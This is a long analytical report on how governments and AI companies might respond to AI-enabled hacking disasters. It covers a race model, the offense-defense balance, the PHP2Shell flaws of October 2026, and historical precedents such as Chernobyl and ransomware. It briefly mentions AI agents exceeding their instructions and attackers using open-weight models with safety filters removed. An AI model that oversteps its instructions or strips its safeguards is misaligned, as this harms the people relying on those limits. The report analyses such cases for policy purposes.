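People who campaign for a pause in AI development argue that people learn from a disaster only if they already have some idea of what it would mean. One campaigner imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while their lawyers suggest other explanations. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on, and the next such story is less shocking. The campaigners educate the public for a living, so they have an interest in saying that people must be prepared before a warning comes. But the scenario is believable, and a hacking campaign spread over a hundred companies could be just as confusing.

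In a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, people who disagreed about AI risk were asked what would change their minds. The sceptics said that an escalating series of AI disasters, ending in 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage, would raise their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.25%. This small increase may be evidence that warnings would pass without adequate action, but it could also reflect confidence that warnings work, because the sceptics may have expected such disasters to provoke a strong public response that would make a worse one less likely.

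People who agree that an incident was a warning still need to know what to fix. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace its probable cause to particular wires and a leaking coolant line, and they changed the spacecraft. If Anyone Builds It contrasts this with AI developers, who can't yet trace unwanted behaviour to its cause inside a model and instead retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. This problem arises when agents exceed their instructions, but not when a criminal misuses a model that is working normally, because the cause is then clear enough.

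Preparation can also favour restrictions. According to the same website, some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave them an excuse for what lc called "a war in the wrong country". Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a modest AI disaster in the same way.

Courts can reduce the problem of interpretation, because a judge can decide whether a company took reasonable care, and whether its failure caused a loss, without taking a view on superintelligence. The people demanding penalties don't need to agree about AI either. The cyber expert quoted in the title of Lake (2026), *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, also wants companies to face criminal charges when their AI hacks. An expert who fears autonomous AI could support the same charges for the opposite reason. But courts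 still have to establish causes, so unclear attribution can defeat a legal claim as well as a political campaign. Most claimants also want compensation, which a developer may be able to pay while continuing as before.

### Why rivals might race on

People could also understand the warnings and still fail to act. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI system that could do all human intellectual work, and concludes that a disaster alone wouldn't make them slow down. The paper isn't about hacking, but the companies and governments in that race are the same ones that would have to slow down after a hacking disaster.

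In the model, *V* is the value of the prize, *I* is the cost of deploying the system, and *p* is the chance that the system is safe. If it isn't safe, both rivals lose *D*. The runner-up gets a share *S* of the prize.

- The rival that deploys first can expect (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*.
- The rival that waits can expect *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a company compares them. As long as the runner-up gets less than half the prize, the company prefers to go first whenever *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*), however large *D* is.

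Deployment is profitable in itself only at a higher value of *V*, when the prize also covers the expected harm from a disaster. Between the two values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", each rival expects to lose by deploying but to lose even more if the other goes first. A worse disaster enlarges this region because it raises the higher value and leaves the lower one unchanged. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that doesn't launch its missiles can expect to survive, so the harm from a war counts only against striking.

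An example with invented numbers shows what affects the decision. In the basic case, the winner gets a prize worth 20 and the runner-up gets nothing. Deployment costs 10, the system is 80% likely to be safe, and each rival loses 100 if there is a disaster.

| Case | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | −14 | −20 | 6 |
| Disaster costs 200 | −34 | −40 | 6 |
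| Rival's system only 70% likely to be safe | −14 | −30 | 16 |
| Rival's system 70% safe, disaster costs 200 | −34 | −60 | 26 |
| Both systems only 40% likely to be safe | −62 | −60 | −2 |
| Runner-up gets a quarter of the prize | −18 | −16 | −2 |
| Liability of 40 if the first system is unsafe | −22 | −20 | −2 |

Doubling the harm from the disaster makes both choices worse but leaves the advantage of going first at 6. If a company also thinks its rival is less careful, the same doubling raises the advantage from 16 to 26. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". A company that believes it is the responsible one has more reason to hurry as the danger grows, so a warning could speed up the race. Several AI companies describe themselves as the responsible one.

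But Tan assumes a warning changes people's estimate of how bad a disaster would be. A hacking disaster could also persuade companies that their systems are less safe than they thought, which lowers *p*. In the example, a fall in *p* from 80% to 40% makes waiting the better choice, because an unsafe system is unlikely to win its owner the prize. Some warnings could therefore slow the race under Tan's formula.

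The winner-takes-all assumption is also doubtful for the AI industry of 2026, when several companies sold capable models at the same time and open-weight developers followed them. In the example, neither rival wants to go first if the runner-up keeps a quarter of the prize. A more valuable prize would restart the race, though, and the size of the disaster would still make no difference. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that general intelligence would give its first owner decisive power over everyone else, in which case the 2026 market is a poor guide.

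Rivals also don't usually share the losses from a hacking disaster equally. After the Hugging Face attack, officials demanded answers from OpenAI, while its competitors could carry on. A loss that falls only on the company responsible isn't offset by equal losses to its rivals, so it discourages that company from going first. But a developer whose models mostly harm people in another country may lose less than its rivals, and so have more reason to hurry.

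The biggest assumption is that the rival will deploy if you don't. In the basic case, a company that deploys first loses 14, while nothing happens if both rivals wait, so a company that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. If the disaster did only 10 in damage, the company would gain 4 by deploying even if its rival waited. A more damaging disaster can therefore make mutual restraint stable. Tan acknowledges that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND reaches this result, but replies that it describes rivals who have not yet started racing. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* gives that reply some support. It observes that the industry carried on through the hacking wave of October 2026 with only short delays, despite its pledges to slow down. Whether a warning helps may therefore depend on whether rivals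 can check that the others have stopped.

Governments can change the result even if the companies don't trust each other. Suppose a regulator makes the first company liable for 40 if its system is unsafe. Only that company pays, so the liability doesn't cancel out, and waiting becomes the better choice. Tan calculates that a liability of 2*D* would make a company as cautious as society would want, because it would then account for both rivals' losses. But nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and the courts might not survive to enforce the payment. Tan therefore proposes that companies deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. A smaller sum would still discourage some deployments. Sharing the prize would also help, because a company would lose less by coming second.

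Tan accepts that a warning severe enough to bring about such rules would work. The model therefore shows what happens if governments leave the incentives alone, but not whether they will. People who expect hacking to lead to bans predict that angry victims will force governments to change those incentives. Changing them is easiest when the rivals are companies in one country. If the United States alone imposed the liability, an American company would have more reason to wait, but its Chinese rival would have just as much reason to race. No regulator has authority over both governments to impose liability on either.

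## The case that AI defence would contain the harm

Some people expect neither a catastrophe nor bans, because they think defenders will get more out of AI than attackers will. A software maker can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and a single repair can protect every customer. AI companies also decide who gets a new model first, so they can give it to the people who maintain widely used software months before criminals have anything as good. On this view, the hacking of 2026 exploits decades of neglected flaws, and attacks will get harder again once defenders have repaired most of them.

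This position holds even if some attacks succeed, as long as defenders keep the damage below the level at which governments would ban AI or institutions would stop working.

### What each side has in its favour

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, and considered how AI would change each one.

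Several of the defenders' advantages come from controlling the network under attack. They can rearrange it so that an intruder's foothold no longer gives access to anything else. They can also run the largest AI model they can afford right next to their own software, while an intruder must either use a small model on the victim's machine or send data out to a bigger one. Lohn gives the example of a gigabyte of software, which a defender can easily scan for flaws but an intruder can't scan or copy elsewhere without risking setting off an alarm. Defenders don't have this advantage with open-source software, which attackers can download and study on their own machines.

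Defenders also outnumber attackers and can share what they learn. Once one company recognises an attack, thousands of others can block it automatically, whereas hackers who share a technique risk teaching it to defenders. Defenders can also limit the damage in advance by keeping backups, manual controls and paper ballots.

Attackers, however, need only one success, and they choose the target and the moment. AI also lets them make many more attempts. If they try ten times as often, each attempt has to be a tenth as likely to succeed to keep the number of break-ins the same.

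Lohn concludes that whether AI will favour attackers or defenders is too complicated a question for a single answer. The best outcome for defenders would be expert-level AI that everyone can use. Every organisation could then protect itself as well as the best-defended large companies do now, and small ones might even become harder targets because they have fewer systems to attack. But hackers would have it too, and good hackers can generally get into anything given enough time. Defenders would win only if flaws were scarce enough that they could find and fix most of them before hackers did, or if they could replace weak software with provably secure designs.

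### Whether the flaws could run out

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens as both sides invest more in a conflict. In their model of the search for software flaws, extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. This is a reason to think that AI defence could contain the harm.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose each side has the same chance, *p*, of finding a given flaw, and that their searches are independent. The attacker benefits only by finding a flaw that the defender missed, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*). This probability is low when both sides search very little, because attackers find almost nothing, and when both search very thoroughly, because defenders have already repaired nearly everything attackers find. It is highest when *p* is 50%.

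This assumes that everyone installs every repair. If only a share *r* of systems do, a given flaw leaves an average of *p*(1 − *rp*) of systems open to attack:

| Chance that each side finds the flaw | Everyone installs repairs | Three-quarters do | Half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 31% | 38% |
| 80% | 16% | 32% | 48% |
| 100% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

If half of systems or fewer get the repair, there is no turning point, and more searching by both sides only helps the attackers. The case for defensive AI therefore depends at least as much on how many people install repairs as on how well AI finds flaws.

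The searches aren't really independent either, because attackers and defenders use similar models and may find the same flaws. This helps a defender who searches first, since the repairs will tend to cover what attackers would have found. But it also means a flaw one company has just found may not stay secret for long. The supply of flaws can also grow. Lohn expects AI to produce a great deal of new code that defenders will have to protect, some of it less secure than what people write now.

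### Where defence slows down

After a flaw is found, someone has to verify that it is real, write a repair, distribute it, and get it installed on every affected machine. AI helps much more with some of these steps than with others, so the patch gap can stay long even as finding flaws gets faster.

In a case that Microsoft published in October 2026, hackers using AI took less than three hours to find a target and gain high-level access to it, according to 신 (2026), in *[글로벌 해킹 비상③·끝]"해커보다 한발 먼저"…각국, AI 방어·법제화 박차*. In November two US senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, wrote to the White House that testing and installing repairs across connected systems can take weeks or months, as reported by Greig and Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*. They wanted AI tools that could find flaws, test repairs and block attacks continuously. Junfeng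 Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had sped up attack but not defence. He thought this might be temporary, because an AI system running alongside a website could one day install urgent repairs without interrupting it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The flaws security researchers found in PHP in 2026 tested every step of this process. PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. Two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that in one of them, PHP runs out of memory, stops its current task and jumps to its clean-up code, which may then treat half-built data as complete. An attacker who made a request fail at exactly the right moment could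 use this to take control. The other flaw let a server reuse information left over from an earlier request.

AI was very good at searching for flaws. In July the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP, and one of its researchers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to take over a server. According to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026), OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day, and OpenAI and Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, then reported other ways to exploit it. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Wiz's researchers said that turning the old flaw into a working attack took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", and that AI had made this much easier. But Daniel Card, a cybersecurity consultant, says that a person at Calif decided where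 to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

AI also helped PHP's maintainers check reports and group those with the same cause. But there were many reports, some of them wrong, and the maintainers say a person still made every decision and worked on every repair.

Writing the repair was much slower. PHP's developers had seen the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, after an outside audit. They feared that a bad repair would break other people's software, and work repeatedly stopped and restarted. The PHP Foundation, which looks after the language, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. It made the problem its top priority on 11 August 2026. Even with a bigger security team and help from several large companies, the repair took another 71 days and came out on 21 October. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that people worked through weekends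 and around the clock towards the end.

Distributing a repair is dangerous because it reveals the flaw. Attackers routinely compare the old and new versions of a program within hours to see what changed, according to *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* by Fastly, which sells protection for websites. The foundation therefore gave the repair to software distributors in confidence and planned to release it to everyone at once on 22 October.

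The plan failed. On 20 October the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, and the foundation brought the release forward by a day. Within about half an hour, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. According to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), the security company Chainguard put out software containing the repair the next morning, more than six hours early, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* dates the first scan by a tool named after the flaws to about ten hours before the official release. By the release, such tools had sent requests from more than 100 internet addresses. About a third of the traffic Fastly recorded up to midday on 22 October came from tools labelled as defensive checks, so some of it was harmless.

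Several governments then told organisations to go offline if they couldn't install the fix immediately. The Finnish government's websites were partly unavailable, and Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the foundation behind Wikipedia took sites down (The Indian Express, *What is PHP2Shell*, 2026; KSL, *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw*). Australia's cyber agency took down the website where it published its advice.

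Installing the repair was the slowest step. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* gives figures from the security company Censys showing that about 9.9 million PHP services had moved to a repaired version by 26 October and 32.4 million had not. About 4.3 million switched on each of 22 and 23 October, but only about 346,000 did so in the last 24 hours of the count. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that more than half of the servers originally exposed were still unrepaired on 19 November. These figures are rough, because many distributors repair PHP without changing its version number, so some servers counted as unrepaired were safe. More than half of all PHP services hid their version and aren't in the count.

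### What PHP shows for each side

Optimists can point out that very little seems to have happened to the unrepaired servers. About three weeks after the release, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, and some experts thought the threat had been exaggerated. According to Adam and Volz (2026), in *What is PHP?*, OpenAI also said that, as far as it knew, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Amazon later disclosed that somebody had tried to exploit them on its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the repair came out. The researchers had found the flaws by August, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI, but it suggests that the secret leaked or that someone else found the flaws independently.

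The low number of break-ins is weaker evidence for defensive AI than it looks. To break in, an attacker needed to know how the target's copy of PHP arranged its memory, which is hard to learn from outside without crashing PHP. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 says many of the attack programs in circulation were AI-written and came from people who didn't know enough to make them work. So a lot of the protection came from how hard these flaws were to exploit. If the next flaw in such widely used software is easy to exploit, tens of millions of servers could still be open to it a month after a fix is released.

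Some break-ins may also be undiscovered. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, says in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that victims usually confirm break-ins weeks or months later. In the worst documented case, an intruder used PHP2Shell to get through a firewall at a US government-affiliated network, took a stored password and tried to get into every user's account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out that a patch does nothing about passwords hackers have already stolen, so an organisation that updated PHP a week late may have protected itself only against later intruders.

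PHP's next security release, on 19 November, fixed 18 more numbered flaws in its newest version, several of them critical, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. Both sides would expect this at this stage. If defenders are using up a limited stock of flaws, they should find many now and fewer later, so the number of serious flaws found in PHP in 2027 would be better evidence than the number found in 2026.

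Defence also did visible harm. On 21 October people lost access to public services because officials feared attacks that mostly hadn't happened. In November banks, airlines and technology companies had outages that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed on the rush to install repairs. He said some systems were "not coming back as expected" after their updates. The kind of automatic repair Yang hopes for would shorten the patch gap, but a mistake in one update could then stop many systems at once.

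### Giving defenders better access

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by letting some of them use models earlier or with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. PHP's maintainers used Anthropic's Mythos and a tool called Daybreak Red to check reported flaws and attacks, and OpenAI coordinated much of the wider response through Patch the Planet. In October, OpenAI said it had found several other significant flaws and expected such discoveries to "increase sharply". But the number of flaws found is an imperfect measure of success, because each one also adds work for a team like PHP's.

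The attack on the coding platform OpenCode in October showed what can happen to a company without this access. OpenCode used leading AI models to defend itself during the 48-hour attack, which worked until the models' safety filters began to block its requests. Designing a filter that avoids this is difficult because defenders ask much the same questions about how a break-in works as attackers do. The attackers could use open-weight models with the filters removed. OpenCode had applied to OpenAI's programme before the attack, and OpenAI happened to accept it during the attack.

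Two Yale law students, Dagher and Xiao, argue in Mint that companies shouldn't have to depend on such luck. They propose an American emergency line that could give hacking victims monitored access to unrestricted AI models for a limited time, such as 72 hours. The government often learns of an attack before the victim does. Since late 2022 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has warned organisations more than 4,300 times that hackers were attacking them. It already knows many potential callers, because nearly 7,800 operators of critical infrastructure have signed up for its free scans. Lying to a government agency is a crime, which the students think would deter impostors.

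It would probably deter Americans more than it would deter hackers in countries that don't extradite them. A hacker who already controlled a company's email could also call for help in its name. The agency could ask callers to prove their identity another way, but each extra check takes time, and the attackers in the case Microsoft described needed less than three hours. CISA would also have to staff the line after job cuts that affected about a third of its employees. Still, the proposal addresses a weakness in the existing programmes, which mostly help organisations that knew to apply in advance.

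### How long the head start lasts

Early access helps defenders most while attackers have nothing comparable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. That lag is a rough estimate of how long defenders have before attackers can use comparable models.

Suppose a new closed model finds a flaw like PHP's on its first day of use, and the repair again takes 71 days. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, the repair would be finished about 50 days before an open-weight model could find the same flaw. With a seven-month lag, the margin would be about 140 days. Both figures are optimistic, because nobody finds every flaw on the first day and some attackers also get hold of closed models, as the hacker of September 2026 did with Claude Code.

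Defenders can find, verify and repair a flaw in secret, but they can't get tens of millions of people to install the repair without publishing it. Publication shows attackers where to look, and working out an attack from a published repair generally takes less skill than discovering the flaw. Defenders therefore lose much of their head start before installation, the longest step, begins. Hosting companies and distributors can partly avoid this by preparing in confidence, as many did for PHP, but every extra company that knows about the flaw may leak it.

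The same lag suggests that the unrepaired PHP servers will become easier to attack between about December 2026 and March 2027. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to build its attack by August 2026, and if open-weight models are four to seven months behind, one of similar ability should be available in that period. Hackers could then use it without restrictions for the difficult parts that most of them failed at in October. A rise in successful PHP attacks during those months would suggest that the calm in November was only a delay, while no rise would strengthen the optimists' case.

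### Who gets left out

The organisations that most need help from AI are often the least able to use it. About 24 million of the PHP services that reported their version in late October ran version 8.1 or older, for which the PHP project issued no official release with the fix. The project published source code for repairing some old versions, but the owner of a small shop's website is unlikely to know how to apply it. Moving to a newer version can mean rewriting parts of the site. Customers of shared hosting companies had to wait for those companies to act. PHP also runs inside network equipment and storage devices whose owners may not know it is there, and some of those devices will never be repaired.

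AI could help with part of this by rewriting old code, and Lohn expects it to benefit small organisations more than large companies that already employ skilled security teams. One company can also protect many neglected websites without any effort from their owners. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, added rules against the known PHP attacks for all its customers, including those on free plans. But attackers can look for requests that the rules don't catch, and an office firewall or storage device may not be behind Cloudflare.

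Criminals who only want money can attack whichever victims are easiest, so better defence at large companies may send more of them to small ones. A catastrophe would still be possible, because the neglected systems don't all belong to small shops. Lohn includes much of critical infrastructure among the less well-protected organisations, and in the United States state and local bodies run a good deal of it, often with small security budgets. A water company that can't take its pumps offline for an update has the same problem as a shop with an old website, but many more people depend on it.

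## What earlier disasters did to policy

If AI defence leaves water companies and hospitals exposed, some of them will suffer serious attacks, and governments will have to respond. After earlier disasters, governments often introduced new measures within a year. Most of these were defensive, while restrictions were rarer and usually relied on laws, institutions or substitutes that someone had already prepared.

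### When crises led to international agreements

Chernobyl led to two treaties within five months, while Three Mile Island led to none. A study written for people who work on AI governance tried to explain such differences by comparing the two nuclear accidents with ozone depletion and Covid-19. The researchers chose well-documented cases that people often compare with AI and that had ended differently. They mainly asked whether each crisis led countries to sign an agreement, which is narrower than asking whether it changed policy.

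After the meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, other governments sent observers and reviewed their own emergency plans, but the accident harmed nobody abroad, and American regulators could correct the failings themselves. Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe in April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation. No country had a legal duty to warn its neighbours. The International Atomic Energy Agency could fill this gap quickly because it already had both Soviet and Western members, and its staff included nuclear experts and treaty drafters.

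The ozone case took longer. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, the gases in many aerosol cans and refrigerators, would damage the layer of the atmosphere that blocks harmful sunlight. Manufacturers fought regulation for a decade. After scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, countries agreed to cut production in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The UN's environment programme had already built a framework for the negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had alternatives it could sell at a profit. The world has since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

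Covid-19 harmed every country, yet governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. The United States stayed out, and nobody has the power to enforce it. Some researchers blame geopolitical rivalry and the dispute over whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

The researchers conclude that agreements are more likely if five conditions hold: a suitable institution exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and a solution is ready. These conditions are plausible, but four cases can't show which of the five matter. Chernobyl met several that Three Mile Island didn't, and any of those could explain why the outcomes differed. The researchers accept that their list is only a rough guide.

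They also found that the response to one accident can make it easier to respond to the next. American nuclear companies responded to Three Mile Island by founding an institute to inspect each other's plants, and after Chernobyl, plant operators around the world copied it. This supports the hope that a response could build up over a series of hacks, although Chernobyl came seven years after Three Mile Island.

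The treaties that followed Chernobyl covered early warning and emergency help but didn't restrict nuclear power. Of the study's cases, only the ozone hole led to an agreement to stop making the dangerous product.

### Six disasters and the measures that followed

The policy lag in the table starts when the harm became public. For Covid-19, it ends at the agreement's adoption, because countries still had to ratify it.

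| Event | Harm | Main measure | Policy lag | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1961 | Over 10,000 babies with severe birth defects, few of them American | US law requiring proof that new drugs work | 11 months | Restrictive |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Partial meltdown, no immediate deaths | Industry inspections, then reform of the US nuclear regulator | 9 months for the inspection body | Mostly defensive |
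| Ozone hole, 1985 | Expected rise in skin cancer | Montreal Protocol | About 3½ years | Restrictive |
| WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017 | Cancelled hospital appointments, about $10 billion in damage from NotPetya | British money for hospital security, US sanctions on Russian hackers | 9 to 11 months | Defensive, with sanctions |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Petrol shortages in the eastern United States | Security directives for pipelines | 3 weeks | Defensive |
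| Covid-19, 2020 | At least 7 million deaths | International pandemic agreement | Over 5 years | Defensive |

In the table, governments responded slowest to the deadliest event and fastest to one that killed nobody, so something other than the amount of harm must have made them act.

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, is the best example for those who expect governments to act before a catastrophe. The FDA, the American drug regulator, had kept it off the market because its reviewer Frances Kelsey wasn't satisfied with the safety evidence. Most of the victims were therefore abroad, but the near miss was enough to change American law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble when the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story in July 1962. President Kennedy signed a stronger version that October.

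The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments required companies to prove that a new drug worked. That requirement wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. The law also ended a rule that let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA didn't object in time. Kefauver's campaign had begun with complaints about drug prices, and the thalidomide disaster gave it new force. This fits Birkland's and Kingdon's accounts of how disasters affect policy.

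Three Mile Island is weaker evidence that disasters lead to restriction than its reputation suggests. According to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, public support for building nuclear plants fell from about 60% to about 45%, with roughly equal opposition. The plant's owners added to the alarm by issuing reassurances they later had to withdraw. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had also opened less than two weeks before the accident. But the resulting reforms did little to improve the regulator, which sometimes failed to inspect plants at all, and the industry's own inspections worked better.

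CNAS (2025) cites a statistical analysis that associates the Three Mile Island accident with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. But American companies had already cut their orders for new reactors from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. The accident may have prevented a recovery, but it can't have caused a decline that began years earlier. If AI has a similar accident, people could later attribute a slowdown to it that had mostly economic causes.

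Italy imposed a clearer ban. Its voters backed three anti-nuclear referendums in 1987, after Chernobyl, and the country had closed all its reactors by 1990. So angry voters can force a ban, even over an accident in another country. *Lessons from Three Mile Island* adds that how strongly the public reacted in each European country had little to do with how much harm Chernobyl's radiation did there.

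Covid-19 led to some restrictions on risky pathogen research, but slowly. In May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The government had acted much faster in 2014. That summer, staff at one federal laboratory mishandled live anthrax and staff at another found forgotten vials of smallpox. Nobody fell ill, but by October the White House had paused funding for similar experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Scientists had already argued about those experiments for years, and it was clear who was responsible for the laboratory accidents, while the cause of Covid-19 is still disputed. Both pauses covered only federal money, so a laboratory with private or foreign funding could continue.

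### Large hacks before AI agents

In May 2017, the ransomware WannaCry spread by itself to about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office estimated that it forced hospitals to cancel about 19,000 appointments. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many hospitals hadn't installed it. The next month NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The United States and Britain blamed Russia's military for NotPetya.

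Both attacks used a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, so critics could blame the US government. Congress didn't pass a bill that would have written into law how the government decides which software flaws to disclose. The White House published its own rules for this, but agencies kept the power to hold some flaws back. Even after about $10 billion in damage, the government restricted its own hacking tools very little.

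The US government responded faster to the attack on Colonial Pipeline. In May 2021 ransomware hit the company's office computers, and the company shut down the pipeline in case the infection spread to the equipment that ran it. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been able to regulate pipeline security for two decades but had mostly relied on voluntary guidance, according to *Pipeline Cybersecurity*, a report for Congress (Parfomak and Jaikaran, 2021). The agency had plenty of warning, since hackers had broken into gas pipeline companies' systems in 2011 and 2012, and congressional auditors had reported weaknesses in its pipeline programme after examining it in 2018 and 2019 (GAO, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2021).

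The TSA issued its first pipeline security directive three weeks after the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, which had led to petrol queues. It required pipeline companies to report attacks, appoint someone to be available around the clock, and look for weaknesses in their systems. A second directive in July required specific protections. The agency could act this quickly because the law lets it issue emergency orders without public comment, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025). Operators objected to the July rules, and the agency made them more flexible, according to The Record's *TSA renews guidelines for pipelines*. The directives expire unless the TSA renews them, which it did every year through 2024.

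The government was much slower where it needed a new law. In March 2022, ten months after the attack, Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious hacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA then had to write the detailed rules. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026. It then missed the September target too. The rules were still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026).

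If the CIRCIA reporting rules take effect in early 2027, as National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts, they will come more than five and a half years after the Colonial Pipeline attack. The pipeline directives came three weeks after the same attack. The reporting law covers far more companies, about 316,000 organisations by one estimate in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), and many of them objected to the cost. But the difference in timing suggests that a government's existing powers strongly affect how quickly it can act.

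### Ransomware as the closest parallel

Ransomware provides a long record of how governments respond to repeated hacking. Criminals have used it on a large scale since at least 2013, when a program called CryptoLocker spread widely. It resembles the AI-enabled hacking wave in most relevant ways: the attacks recur, the victims include hospitals and large companies, and most of the culprits are abroad. Some of its worst damage was also publicly visible. If repeated harm reliably led to restrictions, ransomware should have led to many by now.

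Earlier disasters did lead governments to introduce reporting duties, though piecemeal. American defence contractors must report hacks within 72 hours, and listed companies must disclose serious ones within four days of judging them serious. Both duties apply whatever happens to CISA's delayed rules. Australia has required companies to report ransom payments since May 2025. Governments can use these reports to see how large the problem is, and the reports may help the police, but they don't prevent attacks.

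Sanctions were quicker to arrange because they needed no new legislation. By December 2026 Britain had sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware actors, according to IT-Administrator's *UK*. Many of them live in Russia and can avoid arrest by staying there. Sanctions put more pressure on victims, since paying a sanctioned gang can be illegal. This amounts to a partial ban on payments, although victims often don't know who attacked them.

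Outright bans on ransom payments came late and covered only some victims. North Carolina and Florida have barred public bodies from paying ransoms since 2022. Britain consulted on a similar ban in January 2025, and 72% of respondents supported it, according to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*. In December 2026 the government announced that it would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government gave no timetable. Other private companies could still pay, because the government thought a wider ban would be disproportionate.

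Some security specialists doubt that the British ban on ransom payments would deter many attackers. Participants at a 2025 workshop pointed out that most gangs attack whoever is vulnerable and that British victims are probably under 10% of the world total, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). A hospital that can't pay may also take longer to restore its services. The ban restricts victims' payments, which a government can control more easily than criminals' use of software.

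Software makers mostly escaped liability. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making companies legally responsible for careless security in their products, but Congress passed no such law. The European Union went further in 2024 and extended its product liability rules to software. Those rules cover people's injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, so a company can't use them to sue over sales lost to ransomware. The EU also adopted security requirements for digital products in 2024, but they don't fully apply until December 2027.

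Total ransom payments fell for a second year in 2025, to about $820 million, and fewer than 30% of victims paid, the lowest share on record. Most of the new rules hadn't taken effect by then, so they can't have caused much of the fall. Better backups and police action against the gangs are more likely causes. This is some encouragement for people who expect AI defence to contain the harm, since payments fell without a ban on the underlying technology.

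### The disasters people forget

Lists of disasters that changed policy suffer from selection bias. Thalidomide is famous partly because it led to a law, and a similar disaster that didn't would be less likely to appear in a report like this one. Even Three Mile Island came after reactor accidents that are now forgotten, such as the 1961 explosion of an experimental army reactor in Idaho, which killed three men but drew far less public attention.

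One way to reduce this bias is to include every country in a database, whatever it did after its disasters. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster*, tested whether floods, storms and other natural hazards led to better disaster policy in 85 countries. They compared each country's number of events, deaths, economic losses and people affected in 2007–2011 with its own long-term average. They then checked whether its policies had improved by 2011–2015, using the scores governments gave their own progress on 22 measures such as early warning and education.

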